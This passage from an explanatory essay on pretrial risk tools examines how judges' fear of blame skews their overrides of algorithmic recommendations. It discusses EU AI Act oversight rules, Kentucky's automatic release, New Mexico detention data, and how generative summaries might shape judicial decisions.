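Because of that difference, some of the better judges' apparent skill at predicting misconduct may be skill at choosing release conditions. If supervision helps people get to court, or treatment keeps them out of trouble, a judge who orders these things will see less misconduct among the people she releases, even if she is no better at predicting who is dangerous. A tool that recommends only release or detention does not help judges choose conditions.

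## What this means for human review of algorithms in criminal justice

Many rules for government algorithms depend on a person who can overrule the machine. The reasoning is that a judge or caseworker who looks at each case will notice and correct the algorithm's errors. Courts have accepted this reasoning too. In *State v. Loomis* (2016), the Wisconsin Supreme Court let judges use COMPAS, a commercial risk tool, at sentencing, partly because they were free to disregard its score.

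Human review only works if the reviewer looks for both kinds of error. A judge who fears blame has much more reason to look for dangerous people among those the tool recommends releasing than for harmless people among those it recommends detaining, because nobody will know if she detains someone harmless.

### What one-sided review does to the errors

Suppose a tool recommends releasing 800 of 1,000 defendants and detaining the other 200. If released, 10% of the first group and 30% of the second would commit misconduct. The table compares always following the tool with the decisions of three judges. The two one-sided judges accept every recommendation to detain but jail a quarter of the people recommended for release.

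| Who decides | Release errors | Detention errors |
|---|---|---|
| The tool alone | 80 | 140 |
| One-sided judge who chooses whom to jail at random | 60 | 320 |
| One-sided judge who picks out people with a 20% risk | 40 | 300 |
| Judge who jails 50 people with a 20% risk and releases 50 with a 10% risk | 75 | 135 |

The more skilled of the one-sided judges halves the release errors, but she corrects none of the tool's 140 detention errors and more than doubles their number. Only the last judge reduces both kinds of error, with half as many overrides.

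Few courts override their tools as one-sidedly as in the middle rows of the table. Judges in the mid-Atlantic city released about half of the people their tool recommended detaining. The immigration officers Hausman studied came much closer to that pattern, because they almost never rejected a recommendation to detain.

### The worry about over-reliance

Lawmakers have paid more attention to automation bias, the tendency to accept whatever a machine suggests. Article 14 of the EU's AI Act mentions it by name. According to the European Commission's *Article 14*, which gives the text as amended in July 2026, suppliers must design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, interpret its output, and disregard or reverse that output in any particular case. The supplier must also enable them to "remain aware" that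 they may rely on the system too much, especially when it makes recommendations for human decisions.

The article does not mention the opposite tendency, to reject good advice, or the possibility that an overseer has a personal stake in avoiding one kind of error.

These duties are not yet in force. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) applies them from December 2, 2027, to systems that are high-risk because of how people use them, and from August 2, 2028, to those connected with regulated products. Systems already in use by then are exempt unless their design changes significantly, but those intended for public authorities must comply by August 2, 2030, in any case. The Act doesn't govern American bail courts. It would cover a European court's risk tool only if the tool counted as an AI system and belonged to a high-risk class.

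The same judge can rely on a tool too much and override it too often. The one-sided judges in the table reject 25% of the tool's recommendations to release and none of its recommendations to detain. Overall, they depart from the tool in 200 of 1,000 cases, and an inspector looking for rubber-stamping might conclude from this 20% override rate that they were thinking for themselves. Telling such a judge to trust the tool less could make her decisions worse if she becomes more sceptical only of the advice she already dislikes.

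*Automation bias in the AI Act*, a legal analysis, criticises Article 14 on related grounds. It argues that a rule aimed at suppliers doesn't adequately address design and context as causes of over-reliance, and that the duty to make people aware of automation bias will be hard to enforce. The context includes a judge's next election, which the software's supplier can't control.

The Act's rule on remote biometric identification, such as picking a face out of a crowd, is more concrete. At least two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, although the law allows exceptions for policing, migration, border control and asylum. Nobody has to confirm that there was no match. A similar bail rule would require a second judge to agree to a detention but not to a release.

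### Green's critique and the case for judges

Green (2021), in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, examined 41 such policies and concluded that they have two basic flaws. First, people generally can't do the oversight the policies require. They struggle to tell good advice from bad, deferring to bad advice and overriding good advice. His examples include judges who detain defendants despite recommendations to release them. Second, the promise of oversight makes a questionable algorithm look acceptable. Agencies and vendors can blame the human in charge when something goes wrong, although that person had little chance of preventing it.

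Green would make institutions responsible instead. An agency would have to justify using an algorithm at all and show evidence that the proposed form of human oversight works. The public would then review the justification and evidence, and the agency could adopt the algorithm only with democratic approval.

In a bail court, the agency would need something like the Dane County trial before adopting a tool, and that trial's results would not have helped it much, since judges made almost the same decisions with the PSA as without it. That requirement seems reasonable. The democratic stage is less reassuring, because legislators fear release errors too. Carolina Journal's *Iryna's Law takes effect, restricts pretrial release, cashless bail* reports that North Carolina's legislature fast-tracked its bail law within weeks of the Charlotte killing, by votes of 81 to 31 in the House and 28 to 8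 in the Senate. Requiring public approval can stop an agency from quietly adopting a bad tool, but it does not make detention errors more visible to voters.

Another serious argument for judges' discretion is that its most likely replacement is often a blunt rule, and blunt rules can predict very badly. Several states presume against releasing certain defendants, as Virginia once did. Moore, Ferguson and Guerin (2023), in *How accurate are rebuttable presumptions of pretrial dangerousness*, tested such rules on more than 15,000 felony defendants whom judges had released over four years in Bernalillo County, New Mexico, which includes Albuquerque. Because all of these defendants had been free, the researchers could identify those a proposed rule would have jailed and check whether they had faced new charges.

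At most 8% of the people selected by any of the rules tested had faced a new charge for a violent crime, and at most 5% for a violent felony. Between 71% and 90% had faced no new charge. The broadest proposals, such as jailing everyone charged with a violent felony, were little better than choosing released defendants at random and would have jailed 20 or more people to prevent one violent felony.

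The results cover only people whom judges released. Prosecutors in New Mexico can ask a judge to detain any felony defendant, so the most alarming defendants may already have been in jail, which limits what we can learn about them from these figures. The sample still suits the policy question, because a new presumption of detention would mostly affect people whom judges now release. New charges are also an imperfect measure of crime, because police don't solve every offence and some charges are unfounded.

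The Constitution gives judges a role as well. In *United States v. Salerno* (1987), the Supreme Court upheld the detention of dangerous federal defendants, provided it was "carefully limited". A judge must hold a hearing and find clear and convincing evidence that no release conditions would reasonably protect other people. A risk score doesn't satisfy the hearing requirement, and defendants can't cross-examine it as they could a witness.

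These are good arguments for having a judge decide before anyone goes to jail, but much weaker ones for letting a judge reject a release recommendation in a few words over the phone.

### Where the default sits

McKay describes four ways of combining people and algorithms. In the first three, the decision-maker gets nothing from the algorithm, a prediction, or a prediction with a recommendation. In the fourth, a rule based on the algorithm decides the case. Kentucky's judges and the immigration officers both changed their decisions when the recommendation changed, so the default recommendation seems to matter, although the effect in Kentucky faded within a few years.

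If judges fear blame, officials who set a cut-off can't count on them to correct a mistaken recommendation to detain. Suppose the policy wrongly recommends detention for 100 harmless people. A judge who overrides recommendations only to detain people will send all 100 to jail. If the policy wrongly recommends release for 100 dangerous people, the same judge will probably jail some of them. Officials should therefore want stronger evidence before they recommend detention than before they recommend release.

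The evidence for existing recommendations to detain is not strong. Moore and colleagues note that New Jersey and San Francisco use the PSA to recommend detention, although its designers advise against this. Among the New Mexico defendants with the highest risk score and the violence flag, 7% faced a new violent felony charge and 71% faced no new charge. A policy of detaining the whole group would have jailed about 14 people for each one later charged with a violent felony.

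Defaults also change with politics. In 2018, California enacted a presumption against releasing people "assessed as high risk", but voters repealed it in a 2020 referendum before it took effect. Virginia abolished its presumptions against bail in a party-line vote in 2021, and North Carolina created one in 2025.

### Which decision needs written reasons

Having to give reasons makes a decision slower and easier to criticise, so it matters whether judges must explain decisions to release or decisions to detain. Kentucky requires reasons for refusing release, but a few spoken words are usually enough. One provision, reproduced by NCSL, an association of state legislatures, requires more: a written order with reasons when a court denies release because it considers the defendant a flight risk or a danger to others.

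North Carolina places the heavier duty on officials who release defendants. Bromell explains that it applies to people charged with violent offences and to anyone with three or more convictions in the past ten years, from separate sessions of court, for at least a Class 1 misdemeanour. If police arrest a woman with three such convictions for another minor offence, the official can no longer release her on an unsecured bond or into someone else's custody, which leaves a secured bond or house arrest. The release order must explain in writing why the conditions suit her and show that the official considered her whole criminal history, not just her convictions.

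The official has to write these findings whether he sets bail at $500 or $50,000. A high amount is probably easier to justify on paper, because the record he must discuss already supports one. If he allows release on a first violent charge, he must require a secured bond, with or without house arrest. If the defendant has an earlier violent conviction or was already on release for a violent charge, the official must order house arrest with a secured bond where house arrest is available.

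The extra paperwork gives an official who fears blame another reason to refuse release, but the findings could also protect him. If a released defendant later hurts someone, the official can produce a document showing that he considered the record and followed the statute, which Magistrate Stokes could not easily do in Charlotte. Some officials might then feel safer about releasing people.

It isn't yet clear which effect is larger. The rules cover defendants who came before an official on or after December 1, 2025, so they have been in use for less than a year, according to *Pretrial Release After Iryna's Law*, a set of training slides by Bromell, Cabe and colleagues (2026). Another part of the law takes effect on December 1, 2026. It will require officials to begin involuntary commitment proceedings, which can lead to compulsory psychiatric treatment, when they have reasonable grounds to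 think that a defendant is dangerous to himself or others. In a case like Decarlos Brown's, that might do more good than a larger bond.

Virginia judges must give a written reason for departing from the ordinary sentencing guidelines, but not for ignoring a recommendation for diversion. They follow the guidelines about twice as often as the diversion recommendations. The duty to explain may partly account for the difference, but the guidelines were probably also closer to what judges already wanted to do.

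### Whether a person decides at all

Kentucky went further for minor cases and removed the judge from the release decision. It began automatically releasing lower-risk people charged with certain misdemeanours in a 20-county pilot and expanded the practice statewide on January 1, 2017, according to the Kentucky Department of Public Advocacy (2020), the state's public defender agency.

Under the state supreme court's order, no judge signs the release of a defendant who qualifies, so a judge's fear of blame can't affect that decision. Critics can still blame the court for the order, but they can't easily blame one judge for releasing a particular defendant. Defendants who don't qualify still go before a judge, so nobody is jailed on the score alone.

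*No Money Bail, No Problems* (Albright, 2025) estimates that the programme cut the total hours people spent in detention by 43%. Missed court dates rose by 3.3 percentage points, or about 33 more for every 1,000 people. Rearrests rose by 0.7 points, too little to distinguish from no change. Most people would probably accept that increase in missed court dates for such a large cut in detention, though this depends on how bad they think a missed court date is.

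A Kentucky pretrial official quoted in Arnold Ventures' *Emptier Jails and Quicker Release* says that a pandemic order of April 14, 2020, let staff release people without a judge on a larger scale. The order extended these releases to people charged with nonviolent, nonsexual Class D felonies.

*New Data Helps Pave the Way for Bail Reform in Kentucky* (Spalding, 2021) gives the court administration's figures for April 15 to November 30 in 2019 and 2020.

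| | 2019 | 2020 |
|---|---|---|
| Automatic releases | 15,281 | 31,336 |
| Rearrested after automatic release | 8% | 11% |
| Releases by a judge | 82,633 | 50,738 |
| Rearrested after release by a judge | 8% | 10% |

Spalding, who works for a group that favours bail reform, concludes that releasing more people did not compromise public safety. The table doesn't quite support that, because the rearrest rate after automatic release rose by more than a third. The rate also rose for people released by judges, so something else about 2020 may have been responsible. Or judges may have been left with harder cases once people with easier ones were released automatically. The figures do rule out a disaster, since about nine in ten people were not rearrested under either system.

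Since 2017, the rules had allowed but not required automatic release for many low-level felonies, and Spalding reports that nobody was using the option. It came into use only when the supreme court made it compulsory. This would fit with local officials not wanting to be the ones who had chosen leniency, although they may simply have seen no need to change.

Later orders soon narrowed the expansion by removing several groups, including people rearrested after an earlier automatic release. The number of people in jail awaiting trial rose from roughly 4,490 in May 2020 to 7,148 in December. A rule can protect individual judges from blame, but the court that writes it can still respond to release errors by narrowing it. Some of the expansion seems to have lasted, since the Kentucky Court of Justice's *Pretrial Services* lists certain Class D felonies among the charges on which officers can release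 people without a judge.

Automatic release works well for cases in which almost all defendants behave well and the usual failure is a missed court date. It is a poor fit for domestic violence cases, because the most important facts may be in a victim's statement, which no points checklist includes.

### Counting detention errors

Because detention errors leave no record, a judge who needlessly jails 50 people in a year can believe she has never made that mistake.

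The New Mexico study shows that a court can estimate detention errors without identifying them one by one. It could make a similar estimate for each judge. Suppose a judge jails 40 people who share a risk score and a type of charge, while her colleagues release 400 others like them. Of those 400, 352 (88%) return to court without a new arrest. About 35 of the 40 people she jailed would then probably have done so too. She could fairly answer that she saw something worrying in those defendants. But if she jails far more people than her colleagues and her released defendants behave no better than theirs, that explanation becomes hard to believe.

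Such a report would help a judge who overestimates risk more than it would help one who fears for her job. The second judge may already know that most of the people she jails are harmless. Publishing the figures might reduce her fear of releasing people, since voters and reporters could then use them to criticise needless detention. The figures could also help her defend a release that went wrong.

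The response to the New Mexico findings suggests that this would be hard. A spokesperson for the governor did not dispute the error rates but pointed to the nearly 100 defendants charged with new violent felonies while on release, saying, "that's nearly 100 victims and families". Moore and colleagues accept that victims have every right to ask why the defendant was free. They compare detention to a medical treatment that harms most people who receive it, which doctors would not give based on an inaccurate test. The comparison is fair, but a percentage of needless detentions will rarely move people as much as a named victim does.

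For that reason, a court might do better to report the harm of detention in terms people can picture, such as the number of people who spent a month in jail before their charges were dropped. These cases show that the court jailed people it never convicted, though dropped charges don't prove that those people would have behaved well on release.

### Is it wrong to weigh release errors more heavily?

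A judge might jail many harmless people without thinking about her career. She may believe that one rape or murder is worse than a great many needless weeks in jail, and plenty of people would agree with her. If so, seemingly asymmetric blame may just reflect a reasonable view about harm, and voters may use elections to make sure judges share it.

How far that view holds depends on how many people a court would have to jail to prevent one crime. Under the broadest rules that Moore and colleagues tested, the court would jail at least 20 people to prevent one violent felony. If each of them spent 83 days in jail, as Keith White did in Kentucky, they would spend about four and a half years there in total. The detentions would prevent some other crimes too, though at most about six of the 20 would have faced any new charge. Someone could reasonably think that much detention is justified to prevent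 a murder but not to prevent a fight outside a bar.

Detained people may also lose jobs, homes and custody of their children, and may plead guilty just to get out. Moore and colleagues cite research suggesting that detention makes people more likely to commit crimes later. If this is true, jailing low-risk defendants improves safety less than it seems to, and a judge who cares only about preventing crime has a reason to release more of them.

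Mayson uses a thought experiment to test intuitions about what risk justifies jail. Suppose a state runs a risk tool on everyone who visits the driving licence office, and puts in short-term detention those with at least a 16% chance of arrest in the next six months, the same risk as the "high risk" group in Florida's pretrial tool. Almost everyone would object. A defendant awaiting trial is also legally innocent, and if he is held as dangerous, it is usually to prevent a future crime unrelated to the current charge. Mayson finds no clear constitutional, moral or practical reason to treat him differently from an equally dangerous driver, so if 16% is too low a risk to justify jailing the driver, it is also too low for the defendant.

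Police had probable cause to arrest the defendant, whereas the driver has done nothing. That is a reason to make the defendant stand trial, and perhaps to punish him afterwards, but it isn't clear why it should lower the level of risk at which the state may detain him before trial. If the charge itself shows that he is dangerous, the risk estimate should already include it.

History doesn't settle the question. William Blackstone, the eighteenth-century English jurist, thought it better for ten guilty people to escape than for one innocent person to suffer. As Mayson notes, he accepted many more mistakes when the aim was to prevent crime than when it was to punish it, but he never gave a ratio for prevention.

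A judge can legitimately give more weight to mistaken releases than to mistaken detentions. But if her reasons are moral, she should decide much the same way in an election year as in any other, worry about crimes that never reach the newspapers, and count the harm to the people she jails even though nobody will blame her for it. Fear of blame gives her no reason to do any of these things. Voters who punish a judge for a release aren't really endorsing a particular weighting of the two errors either, because they have seen the harm from release but not the harm from detention. When Californians in a survey considered risk in the abstract, the typical respondent accepted release at a risk of up to 33%.

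It also matters who chooses the weights. Kentucky's legislature set a cut-off that favoured release, and *Salerno* requires strong evidence before a court may detain someone as dangerous. A judge who privately applies a stricter standard, however sincerely, is replacing a public decision with her own. Legislators who think the law is too lenient can change it openly, as North Carolina's did.

### Newer AI tools

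The evidence from Kentucky, Virginia, Dane County and the mid-Atlantic city comes from tools that turn a few facts into points. Courts may later use very different software, such as a language model that reads the police report and writes a summary for the judge. European Union rules from July 2026 treat these as separate technologies, giving the organisations that certify AI systems one code for machine learning on structured data, such as a table of convictions, and another for generative AI.

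The incentive problem should persist even if the software changes, because nobody can see what a detained defendant would have done if released. McKay points out that lenders likewise learn whether a borrower repays only if they make the loan.

It is much harder to guess how strongly judges would respond to a newer tool that writes summaries. A judge can check a twelve-question form in a minute, but she can't easily check a fluent two-page summary against the records behind it, so she may rely on the summary more. A summary can also influence her without recommending anything. If it opens with an old arrest for assault and mentions the defendant's job in the last line, it pushes her towards detention. A court looking for overrides would then find no recommendation to compare with her decision. To learn how its judges use such a tool, a court would have to record a definite recommendation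 in every case before the judge decides.
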